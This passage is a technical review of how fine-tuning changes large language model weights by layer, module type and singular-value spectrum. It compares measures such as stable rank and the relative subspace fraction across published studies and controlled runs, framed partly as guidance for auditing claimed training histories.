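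In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch for activations. They fully fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion weights on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They then estimated how much each connection between attention heads and feed-forward blocks contributed to the right answer. The most important parts were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most.

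*DiaBlo* (2025) provides another kind of evidence by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B eight layers at a time and measuring accuracy on GSM8K.

| Layers trained | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.7% |
| 8–15 | 58.9% |
| 16–23 | 40.5% |
| 24–31 | 31.6% |

Zhao and colleagues also got poor results from training only the last layers. Training only the first layers did badly too, unlike in *DiaBlo*. With LoRA adapters in one middle fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers, accuracy on GSM8K was 37.5%, compared with 28% when a similar number of trained weights was spread across every layer. Both experiments show which layers are effective to train alone, but the useful change may be in different layers when all of them are trained.

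### Ordinary causes of an uneven profile

Many training choices leave sharp edges or slopes in a depth profile. The table lists common ones and the shape that each should produce.

| Cause | Expected depth profile |
|---|---|
| Frozen lower layers | exact zeros up to one layer, then ordinary values |
| Learning rate that falls towards the input | smooth rise towards the output |
| Adapters on chosen layers | non-zero values only in those layers |
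| Training a single layer | one non-zero row |
| Layers copied from another derivative | one band with a different size or direction of change |
| Frozen routers | zeros for the routers at every depth |
| Inserted layers | apparent mismatch from the first insertion onwards |

Freezing and a low learning rate can both leave little change in the early layers, but freezing leaves every entry exactly the same. A learning rate that falls towards the input should make the size of the change follow a regular curve across layers. Billa's standard setup multiplies the rate by 0.95 for each layer further from the output, so the first layer of a 32-layer model would get 20% of the last layer's rate. If the gradients are otherwise similar, the RMS change falls by 5% per layer towards the input, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

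Even a delta confined to one layer can have an ordinary explanation. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) fine-tuned only layer 1 of Llama 2 7B with a zeroth-order method, which estimates the direction of improvement by perturbing the weights and comparing losses instead of computing gradients. The model reached 90.8% on a sentiment test. Training layer 30 as well raised this to 91.5% but lowered the score on a reasoning test from 87 to 86. A single changed layer is therefore consistent with a publisher's claim to have used this method, but not with a claim of ordinary full fine-tuning.

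Layers copied from another model produce a band like the one in Lee and colleagues' grafted models. The delta from the instruct model is exactly zero outside the copied span. If the auditor can find the donor model, the weights inside the span should match the donor's exactly.

Mixture-of-experts models also have routers, small matrices that choose which experts process each token. According to *Router Prior Bias* (2026), some common training tools leave the routers out of post-training, so it is not unusual for the experts to change while the routers stay the same.

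Inserting layers into a model shifts the numbers of the layers after them, so they no longer match the base model's. Suppose a developer expands a 32-layer model to 40 layers by adding a copy of the preceding layer after every fourth one, and trains only the copies. Counting from 0, the new layer 4 is a copy of the base model's layer 3, and the base model's own layer 4 has become layer 5. Subtracting layers by number would compare unrelated weights from layer 4 onwards, with cosines near 0. The auditor should instead match each layer to the base layer with the highest cosine. The 32 original layers then have a delta of zero, and each new layer can be compared with the one it was copied from.

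## How change is spread over attention, feed-forward and other modules

Fine-tuning changes the seven projections in a layer in different directions and by different amounts. Much of the difference in direction comes from how backpropagation computes gradients.

### Why reading and writing matrices change differently

Suppose a matrix W turns an input vector a into an output y = Wa. For each token, backpropagation computes the upstream gradient δ, the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of y. The token contributes the outer product δaᵀ to the gradient of W, and the entry in row i and column j of this matrix is δᵢaⱼ. For a = (3, 1) and δ = (0.2, −0.1), the matrix has rows (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.3, −0.1). Each row is a multiple of a, and each column is a multiple of δ. The full gradient is the sum of these matrices over all tokens, so its rows are weighted sums of inputs and its columns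 are weighted sums of upstream gradients.

The residual-stream directions in a projection's gradient come from the activations if the projection reads from the stream (query, key, value, gate and up), and from the upstream gradients if it writes to the stream (output and down).

Activations are concentrated in a few directions whatever the training objective. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measured the inputs to the attention blocks of OLMo 2 1B. Across ordinary text, SFT and DPO, the strongest 50 of 2,048 directions carried 30–42% of the energy, compared with 2.4% if it were spread evenly. Matrices that read from the residual stream should therefore change more than average along these directions in any kind of training.

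### The relative subspace fraction

To test this, Ruscio and Thompson define a relative subspace fraction. Take k directions in a residual stream that is d numbers wide, and let Π be the projection that keeps only the part of a vector along those directions. The share f of a delta's energy that lies along them is

f = ‖ΔW Π‖² / ‖ΔW‖² for matrices that read from the stream

f = ‖Π ΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖² for matrices that write to it

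A randomly oriented delta has, on average, a fraction k/d of its energy in the subspace. The relative subspace fraction is f / (k/d), so the value expected by chance is 1. In the 2×2 example, 90% of the energy of ΔW lies along the input direction (1, 1). The expected share for one direction out of two is 50%, so the relative subspace fraction is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

Ruscio and Thompson use k = 50 and two sets of directions. The main input directions are those along which a layer's inputs vary most on Wikipedia text. The main prediction directions are those that the output head amplifies most when it turns a residual vector into token scores. The table gives average fractions for released models after SFT or preference tuning, measured against their base models.

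| Module types | Main input directions | Main prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| query, key | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| value, gate, up | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| output, down | 1.28 | 1.10 |

The averages cover 14 comparisons, or 12 for the middle row. Query and key deltas have about twice the share of their energy in the main input directions that random deltas would have, while output and down deltas have close to the random share in the prediction directions. In a stream 4,096 wide, twice the random share is still only 2.4% of the delta's energy.

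The value for query and key matrices ranges from 1.22 to 3.14 across the comparisons, so neither 1.3 nor 3 would be unusual in an audit. The comparisons also overlap, because they cover only seven base models and the delta from a base model to its DPO version is mostly SFT. For OLMo 2 7B, the value is 1.71 from base to SFT and 1.70 from base to DPO, but 2.67 from SFT to DPO.

### The same pattern under other objectives

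The pattern also appears in pretraining. Over the last 15,000 pretraining steps of Pythia-410M, a small research model, the query and key deltas had a relative subspace fraction of 3.30 in the main input directions, and the fraction was above 1 in all 24 layers. Ruscio and Thompson then trained three copies of the finished model for 128 steps each.

| Training | Query and key, input directions | Output and down, prediction directions |
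|---|---|---|
| More Wikipedia text | 6.91 | 1.42 |
| SFT | 3.52 | 1.42 |
| DPO | 3.74 | 1.42 |

The first value is probably inflated, because the training text and the text used to find the input directions came from the same collection. The DPO run was also too short for the model to learn much. It made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one on only about half of the test pairs. The experiment is good evidence that each objective produces the pattern, but not that the objectives differ.

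A further test shows that the pattern depends little on what the model is learning. When Ruscio and Thompson paired each upstream gradient with the activation of a different, randomly chosen token, the relative subspace fraction of the query and key gradients barely changed, going from 10.0 to 9.8 for Wikipedia text and from 7.6 to 7.9 for SFT and DPO.

AdamW then weakens the pattern by dividing each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, which reduces the advantage of the strongest directions. In these runs, the fraction fell from 10.0 in the raw gradient to 5.9 in the AdamW step for Wikipedia text, and from 7.6 to 3.1 for SFT and DPO. Two models fine-tuned on the same data with different optimizers could therefore have different fractions.

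Updates to the output and down projections can be structured despite their near-random result. In OLMo 2 1B, 50 of the 2,048 directions held 41–59% of the variance of the upstream gradients at these matrices' outputs, but those directions overlapped little with the prediction directions. In Pythia-410M, the two sets overlapped strongly only early in pretraining, peaking at five times the chance level at step 1,000. The output and down matrices acquired most of their alignment with the prediction directions during that period, and later training changed them in other directions.

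E5-Mistral-7B, a later fine-tune trained to give related texts similar vectors, was an exception, with a fraction of 1.71 in the prediction directions compared with at most 1.21 in the 14 comparisons. A high value in the output and down projections is therefore unusual for a chat model, but this kind of training is at least one ordinary explanation for it.

### Shares of the total change

A module type's share of the total squared change depends heavily on how many weights it has. Dividing its share of the change by its share of the weights and taking the square root gives its RMS change relative to the RMS change across all the weights. The table lists this ratio for the two medical fine-tunes in *Beyond Endpoint Gains*.

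| Model | Module types | Share of weights | Share of squared change | RMS change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | attention | 12.6% | 12.2% | 0.98 |
| | gate and up | 58.2% | 59.6% | 1.01 |
| | down | 29.1% | 28.2% | 0.98 |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | attention | 16.7% | 35.0% | 1.45 |
| | gate and up | 55.6% | 55.8% | 1.00 |
| | down | 27.8% | 9.2% | 0.58 |

In HuatuoGPT-o1, typical weights in all module types moved almost equally far, as one would expect from AdamW.

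MedGemma's down projection changed least in absolute terms, but its relative norm of 0.37 is the highest of the three feed-forward types. The relative norm is high because the original weights were small, only about 40% as large as those in the gate and up projections, judging from these figures. Either measure alone would mislead an auditor about how training changed this matrix.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* covers two fine-tunes of NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5, the largest model with published shares of change by module. Both used LoRA on chosen modules. In the bf16 release, the Mamba input projections account for 52% of the squared change, the shared experts for 43% and attention for 6%. The Mamba projections are spread over 40 layers, the shared experts over 40 other layers, and attention over only 8. Per layer, the shares are about 1.3%, 1.1% and 0.7%, so the gap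 between Mamba and attention shrinks from ninefold to less than twofold. Dividing by the number of weights would be better still, but the published count of 5.09 billion adapted weights covers all three groups together.

Rounding also affected these shares. Before the developers merged the adapter into the bf16 weights, 58% of its squared norm was in the Mamba projections, 36% in the shared experts and 6% in attention. The shared experts' share then rose because rounding preserved 37% of their update's norm, compared with 32% for the Mamba projections.

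The second fine-tune stores most of its weights in a mix of 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The updates were too small to change any 4-bit value in the shared experts, so the developers trained the latent projections around the experts instead. In that release, Mamba accounts for 78% of the change, attention for 12% and the latent projections for 10%. Both models learned from the same data, so most of the difference between their profiles comes from the storage format and the choice of modules.

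### Which projections change most

The attention projections that change most during fine-tuning can differ between models. *TopoTuner* (2026) fully fine-tunes three models on four datasets and ranks each model's attention matrices by average relative change per weight. On GSM8K, 28 of the 30 most-changed matrices in Llama 3.1 8B were value or output projections, while all 30 in Qwen3-8B were query or key projections. In Mistral 7B, value and output projections made up 17 of the top 30 on GSM8K and 28 or 29 on each of the other three datasets. The rankings for Llama and Qwen were similar across datasets, which suggests that an auditor should compare a suspect delta with those of other derivatives of the same base model.

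These rankings do not translate directly into relative norms, because *TopoTuner* divides each weight's change by its original size before averaging, so a few weights close to zero can dominate the result. Low precision probably affected the rankings too. In the Llama run on GSM8K, 72% of the weights moved by no more than a millionth, despite about 2,800 steps at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With fp32 master weights, nearly all of them should have moved further, so the run probably updated bf16 weights directly. In that case, matrices with smaller weights would rank higher partly because rounding erased fewer of their updates.

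The spectrum of the change also varies by module type and by model. In Altaf's SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable rank of the query deltas was an eighth of the noise baseline, while that of the value deltas was almost half. In SmolLM2-360M, the stable rank of the value deltas was about a thirteenth of the baseline, making them nearly as concentrated as the query deltas.

Gradient size is a poor substitute for measuring the delta. *GradES* (2025) found larger gradients in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices while fine-tuning a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model, and concluded that feed-forward matrices need more steps to converge. However, it summed the absolute gradients of all the entries in each matrix, which tends to give larger matrices higher totals, and gradient size hardly affects the size of AdamW's updates.

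### Module types that change most are not always needed

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* also tested which parts of MedGemma's delta produce its higher medical scores. Adding only the feed-forward delta to the original model gave 70% of the gain, and adding only the attention delta gave 36%. These figures are close to the two groups' shares of the squared change, 65% and 35%. Adding the deltas of randomly selected matrices, with as many weights in total as the feed-forward group, gave 81% of the gain on average, so the feed-forward matrices do not seem to contribute more than other matrices would.

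Training only some module types shows a similar pattern. Ruscio and Thompson trained LoRA adapters on one group of modules at a time, with the same number of trained weights in each case. Adapters on the query and key matrices achieved 83% of the loss improvement from adapters on all groups. Adapters on the output and down projections, or on the value, gate and up projections, matched the full improvement.

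Fine-tuning can work even when the matrices that change most are frozen. For Llama 3.1 8B, *TopoTuner* froze all the feed-forward matrices and the six value and output matrices that its method had picked out as changing most. Compared with full fine-tuning, this lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 96.0% on one sentiment test and from 90.7% to 83.6% on another.

### Norm gains and biases

Measurements of norm gains and biases are scarce. Altaf, *Beyond Endpoint Gains*, and Ruscio and Thompson all omit both from their comparisons of module types, and Wang's layer averages combine norm gains with the matrices. The arithmetic of training still gives some idea of what to expect.

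A norm gain near 1 should rarely change in a bf16 file. After 1,000 random steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a typical weight has moved by about 0.0003. A gain of exactly 1 would have to fall by about 0.002 or rise by about 0.004 to round to another bf16 value, so it would almost always round back to 1. Unchanged norm gains are therefore weak evidence that the developer froze them. Near 0.1, bf16 values are much closer together, so many gains of that size should change.

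If norm gains change a lot, the auditor should check the matrices that follow them. Doubling a gain and halving the matching column in every matrix applied to the norm's output does not change the model's behaviour. Some developers fold all the gains into the next matrices and set the gains to 1, which can produce large deltas without any training.

Many Llama-style models have no biases, but Qwen2.5 has them on its query, key and value projections. A bias acts like an extra matrix column whose input is always 1, so its gradient is the sum of the upstream gradients. A bias's delta therefore depends on the activations only indirectly, and the relative subspace fraction for input directions does not apply to it.

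### Routers and experts

Data on mixture-of-experts models are also scarce, especially for full fine-tuning. The Nemotron study doesn't show how fine-tuning changes the routers or the 512 routed experts in each layer, because its adapters left them unchanged.

The outer-product argument predicts how a router's weights change. A router has one row of weights per expert, and an expert's score is the dot product of its row with a token's vector x. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) shows that when the router sends a token to an expert, the gradients of the expert's router row and of its input-side weights are both proportional to x. The router rows of unselected experts get no gradient from that token. Each router row and its expert's input-side weights therefore accumulate the same token vectors, scaled differently.

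After full fine-tuning, the delta of a router row should therefore tend to align with the main input directions of its expert's delta. This alignment would probably be missing if someone had replaced the expert by hand. But it would also be missing if the developer had frozen the routers, which *Router Prior Bias* describes as common practice, so its absence is only weak evidence of a replacement.

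Experts can also change by very different amounts for ordinary reasons. Nemotron-3.5 sends each token to 22 of its 512 routed experts, so the average expert processes about 4% of the tokens. A narrow dataset may hardly use some experts. An expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient from the training examples, so its delta should be zero apart from weight decay. *Router Prior Bias* also describes ESFT, a method that freezes experts according to their relevance to the task.

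Evidence about how experts are used is easier to find than measurements of how weights change. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites earlier work in which routing became stable early in pretraining, and tracks how the importance of experts and neurons changes between the base model and SFT. Routing can stay the same even when the router's weights change. For example, adding the same vector to every router row changes all the scores by the same amount, so the same experts are chosen.

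## The singular value spectrum of a full fine-tuning delta

A full fine-tuning delta nearly always has full rank in the strict sense, because none of its singular values is exactly zero. Researchers therefore use less strict measures to estimate how many directions contribute substantially to the delta. These measures can differ so much that one paper calls fine-tuning deltas low-rank and another calls them high-rank, even though neither contains a measurement error.

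### Five measures of rank

A made-up example delta has the eight singular values 6, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. In the table, σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value. Direction i's share of the energy is pᵢ = σᵢ² / (sum of all σ²), and its share of the sum of the singular values is qᵢ = σᵢ / (sum of all σ).

| Measure | Definition | Made-up delta |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 8 |
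| Entropy effective rank | exp(−sum of qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 6.3 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest top directions that hold 90% of the energy | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / (sum of pᵢ²) | 2.0 |
| Stable rank | (sum of σᵢ²) / σ₁² = 1 / p₁ | 1.4 |

The total energy is 36 + 3 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 52, and the strongest direction holds 36 of it, or 69%. The stable rank is 52/36, or 1.4. The top three directions hold 85% of the energy and the top four hold 92%, so the 90% energy rank is 4. If all eight singular values were equal, every measure would equal 8.

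Roy and Vetterli introduced the entropy measure in *The Effective Rank* as a version of rank that can take fractional values. It uses σ instead of σ², so weak directions count for more. Rudelson and Vershynin's *Sampling from large matrices* uses stable rank, which it calls numerical rank, as a relaxation of ordinary rank that small perturbations barely affect. But stable rank depends heavily on a single direction, so it can stay near 1 when one singular value dominates many active directions. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) prefers effective rank for this reason. Raising the top singular value of the made-up delta from 6 to 60 lowers its stable rank to 1.004 and its effective rank to 2.0, although the other seven directions are unchanged.

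Altaf points out that several of these measures belong to one family:

R_α = (sum of pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

R_α counts the non-zero directions at α = 0, equals the participation ratio at α = 2, and approaches the stable rank as α goes to infinity. A larger α gives more weight to the strongest directions, and R_α never rises as α grows. A delta's stable rank is therefore expected to be lower than its threshold count. The useful comparison is between a delta and a random matrix on the same measure.

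### The noise baseline

Suppose an m × n matrix has independent random entries of typical size s. Its squared Frobenius norm is about s²mn. As in the estimate of the rounding floor, its largest singular value is about s(√m + √n), by the Bai–Yin law, which *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) covers. Dividing the first by the square of the second gives the noise baseline:

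stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²

For the matrices of Llama 3 8B, the values are:

| Module type | Shape | Stable rank of noise | Share of maximum rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| query, output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,024 | 25% |
| key, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 455 | 44% |
| gate, up, down | 4,096 × 14,336, either way round | about 1,740 | 42% |

A stable rank of 1,000 is thus about what noise would produce in a query matrix, but 43% below what noise would produce in a gate matrix. Differences in raw stable rank between module types would mostly reflect the shapes of the matrices.

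Altaf checked the formula by subtracting one random initialization of Qwen2.5-0.5B from another. For every matrix shape, the stable rank as a share of the maximum was within 0.01 of the prediction.

The base model's own weights fall below this baseline, and so did the false delta from the mismatched OLMo 2 pair. A low stable rank therefore shows that a matrix has structure, but not that the structure came from fine-tuning.

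### Altaf's controlled runs

Altaf's matched runs on instructions, Wikipedia text, code and shuffled Wikipedia text, already compared by size, also show what shapes the spectrum. Altaf ran all four on both Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, with 10,000 examples for SFT. The DPO runs, with either real labels or half the labels swapped, used 10,000 preference pairs and were done only on the Qwen model.

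The table gives the results for Qwen as percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over all 168 projection matrices. The last column shows the share of energy in the strongest direction.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT delta | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| Wikipedia delta | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
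| Code delta | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Shuffled-word delta | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| DPO delta | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Swapped-DPO delta | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Base model's weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 | 0.6 |

The SFT delta's threshold count is 97% of the available directions, 2% below that of noise. Its effective rank is 12% below noise, its 90% energy rank 25% below, and its participation ratio 50% below. Its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, the largest gap of the five measures.

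The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value lowers the count to 79% of the maximum for the SFT delta, but only to 96% for noise.

These figures all fit a spectrum with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The tail contains most of the directions and energy, so measures that count directions give high values. The strong directions are far stronger than chance would produce, which lowers the stable rank. Removing the strongest direction from each matrix raises the SFT delta's stable rank only to 12.6%, compared with 44.0% for noise, so a single outlier per matrix does not explain the gap.

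Altaf did not test where the strong directions come from. One likely source is that each layer's inputs are concentrated in a few directions. The long tail could come from noise due to the choice of training examples.

In a delta profile of the SFT run, stable rank varies more by module type than by depth. It averages between 9% and 10% of the maximum in every quarter of the network. Compared with noise of the same shape, it is about 8 times lower in the key and gate projections, 7 times lower in the up projections, 4 times lower in the output projections and 3.5 times lower in the down projections.

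The contrast with noise is stronger on SmolLM2. The stable ranks of the SFT, Wikipedia and code deltas are 10 to 17 times lower than that of noise, and the shuffled-word delta's is 39 times lower.

### Thirteen released pairs

Altaf made the same measurements on official releases from 135 million to 8 billion weights.

| Delta | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Times below noise |
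|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, base to instruct | 97.1% | 8.6% | 35.4% | 4.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M, base to instruct | 96.4% | 3.9% | 35.6% | 9.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to instruct | 95.9% | 7.5% | 33.6% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 99.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 96.9% | 5.1% | 43.2% | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to instruct | 98.9% | 12.4% | 34.2% | 2.8 |
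| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 98.0% | 8.2% | 37.3% | 4.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT stage | 93.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% | 4.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO stage | 90.8% | 1.2% | 33.6% | 27 |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning stage | 92.2% | 1.3% | 33.6% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 98.1% | 19.4% | 43.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 98.7% | 19.1% | 43.2% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 20.0% | 43.2% | 2.2 |

Every delta has a threshold count above 90% and a lower stable rank than noise. Depending on the delta, an average of 22 to 243 singular values per matrix are larger than any that noise of the same size would have.

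The range is so wide that an auditor would need to know more about the model before calling a stable rank of 4% or 28% unusual. The two extreme values, for the OLMo 2 DPO and reinforcement learning stages, come from deltas in which most directions are below the rounding floor, so they are weak evidence about those methods.

The kind of training doesn't predict which delta is more concentrated either. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B has a more concentrated delta than the instruct release of the same base model, but Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B has a much less concentrated delta than the 1.5B instruct release. Altaf's SFT of Qwen2.5-0.5B gave a stable rank of 9.7%, about a third of the official instruct release's 28.0%, and Altaf could not explain the difference.

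### How a delta can look both low-rank and high-rank

In *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) made an early claim that deltas are low-rank. To save storage, they replaced each delta with a low-rank approximation, and they reported that this preserved performance on various tasks.

A year later, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and computed the 90% energy rank of the deltas. Even at their earliest checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, this rank was 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks. It grew with further training, and was higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention and in the middle layers than in the first and last.

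For one 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix, Biderman and colleagues report that capturing 90% of the energy takes about 2,000 directions in both the weights and the delta. Based on the distribution of singular values in large random square matrices, a noise matrix of this size would need about 2,090, or 51% of its directions, so the query delta was close to noise by this measure. Biderman and colleagues noticed the resemblance and showed that adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spectrum.

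Altaf's measurements show how both claims can hold. A low-rank approximation works to the extent that the strong directions produce the fine-tuned behavior, while the energy rank is high because many weak directions together hold much of the energy. In the Qwen3-0.6B delta, keeping only the strongest directions, as many as the stable rank (an eighth of the total on average), retains 41% of the energy. Deleting the rest lowered accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems from 63.4% to 59.3%. Deleting only the weakest 17% of directions, which hold 1.1% of the energy, had no measurable effect.

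Biderman and colleagues analysed only continued pretraining and thought instruction tuning might produce a delta of lower rank. It did not in Altaf's small runs, where the 90% energy rank was 54.1% of the maximum for SFT and 53.1% for training on Wikipedia text.

### Why the singular values of W barely move

Many papers compare the singular values of the full weight matrix W before and after fine-tuning instead of measuring ΔW. This comparison misses most of the change, as a small example shows. Suppose W has singular values 10 and 2, and the coordinates follow its singular vectors:

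| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10, 0 | 0, 2 |
| W with 0.5 added on the diagonal | 10.5, 0 | 0, 2 |
| W with 0.5 added off the diagonal | 10, 0.5 | 0, 2 |

The diagonal change raises the top singular value by 0.5. The off-diagonal change is the same size and sends part of the second input to a new output. It raises the top singular value by only 0.013 and lowers the other by 0.003. To a first approximation, only the diagonal part of a delta affects the singular values of W. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the diagonal of a random delta holds about 1/4,096 of the delta's energy.

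By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW changes each singular value of W by at most the spectral norm of ΔW. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with weights of typical size 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of 82, so a delta with a relative norm of 1% has a Frobenius norm of 0.82. If the delta's stable rank is about 228, which is 4.5 times lower than that of a noise matrix, its spectral norm is 0.82/√228 = 0.054. If W's spectrum is at least as concentrated as that of noise, W's largest singular value is at least 2.6, so the delta can change it by at most about 2%.

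A related inequality limits the change in all the singular values together. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) measures this as a normalized spectral shift:

‖σ(W+ΔW) − σ(W)‖ / ‖σ(W)‖

Here σ(W) is the list of singular values of W. The shift cannot exceed the relative norm of ΔW. *The Path Not Taken* reports almost identical singular values before and after RLVR, and larger distortion from SFT. If ΔW has a relative norm of 0.1%, the shift can be at most 0.1%, so part of the contrast between RLVR and SFT follows from the sizes of their deltas alone.

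### Does fine-tuning amplify the top singular values?

In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude that full fine-tuning mainly amplifies the top singular values of W and leaves the others almost unchanged. They trained Llama 3 8B on 170,000 commonsense questions and plotted selected matrices from randomly chosen layers. They did not compare the change with a random one of equal size.

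Studies of other models do not find that fine-tuning generally amplifies W's strong directions, though it can in a particular run, because the delta's strong directions may line up with them. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) reports that instruction tuning and training on long reasoning examples multiply the main singular values by nearly the same factor, with a larger factor for the output projections of reasoning models.

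In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), Jin, Lv and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on a card game, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. The singular values of the query, key and value matrices changed by at most 0.005, with no consistent sign. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports the same range and no systematic amplification.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) ran the broadest test, in *GRRR*, on 12 chains of post-training stages in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The cosine between the singular values of W before and after each stage was always above 0.9999. By the inequality above, any delta with a relative norm below 1.4% would also give a cosine above 0.9999, so the result is informative mainly for larger deltas. Uniform scaling doesn't change the cosine, so the result is also compatible with He and Cao's.

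Qi and colleagues then tested whether the diagonal part of each delta matters for behaviour. They removed it from every projection matrix and measured the average score on five maths benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had raised the score by at least a point, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's.

The exception, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. Without the diagonal part, it often kept reconsidering without reaching an answer, and its use of "Wait" rose from 46 to 172 times per answer. For maths, at least, the useful part of a delta is mostly in changes that barely affect the singular values of W.

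### A random update that breaks the model

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, found that W has almost the same effective rank, about 85% of the maximum, in seven base models and their instruct versions. In Qwen3-14B, for example, one key matrix has an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. They took this stability as evidence that post-training is superficial and mostly draws on abilities the base model already has.

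Altaf reproduced the measurement and, as a control, used the random updates that ruined Qwen3-0.6B's performance on maths. The table shows the accuracy scores and the change in effective rank.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base model plus Gaussian noise, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
| Base model plus the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
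| Instruct model (the real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The destructive random updates leave the effective rank almost unchanged, and the real update changes it even less. A stable effective rank therefore can't be used to distinguish a superficial change from a deep or destructive one.

Between 29% and 59% of the damaged models' answers hit the token limit, but this does not explain the collapse, because only 7–8% of the finished answers were correct, compared with 63% for the base model. Adding noise to the instruct model lowered its accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%. These accuracy tests cover only one small model and one benchmark.

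In all seven base and instruct pairs in Altaf's sample, both the real and the random update changed the effective rank of W by at most 0.5%. The random update changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real one, so real updates have some structure by this measure, but it is only visible in comparison with the random control.

Wu and colleagues also used the effective rank of ΔW to edit instruct models. Their method keeps the strongest directions, up to the effective rank, and shrinks the others. The cutoff is very high because the effective rank of a delta is close to its noise value. In Qwen3-0.6B, the edit leaves 98.9% of the delta's energy unchanged.

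Wu and colleagues report that the edit raised this model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 23.7% to 28.8%. Altaf used a different evaluation setup and found a gain of less than one point, within the margin of error, and no detectable change on GSM8K with the recommended setting. Scaling the whole delta to about three quarters of its size raised GSM8K accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8% but seemed to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. Choosing directions by effective rank did not help on either benchmark.

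### Different training, nearly the same spectrum

The spectrum is a poor guide to what a model learned. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code differ by less than half a percentage point. They differ more on SmolLM2, at 2.0% for Wikipedia, 2.5% for instructions and 3.4% for code. Repeating these runs with other seeds and data samples changed the values by at most 0.03 points, so the differences are not due to seed or sampling. But the value for instructions falls between those for Wikipedia and code, so it can't be used to identify instruction tuning.

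Stable rank also depends on the amount of training. Training on code for as many steps as SFT took about 2.6 times as many tokens and raised the stable rank from 9.4% to 11.4% on Qwen and from 3.4% to 4.2% on SmolLM2. Two deltas from the same kind of data can therefore differ more in stable rank than a delta from instruction tuning and one from training on Wikipedia.

Preference labels make even less difference. On pairs held out from training, the two DPO runs with real labels favoured the preferred answer 65% and 74% of the time, while the run with half the labels swapped was at chance (51%). Yet the stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.4% with real labels and 5.5% with swapped labels. The main directions of the deltas were about as similar between the real-label and swapped-label runs as between the two real-label runs. DPO evidently produces a characteristic spectrum whether or not the model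 learns a preference, at least in this small model with modest preference training.

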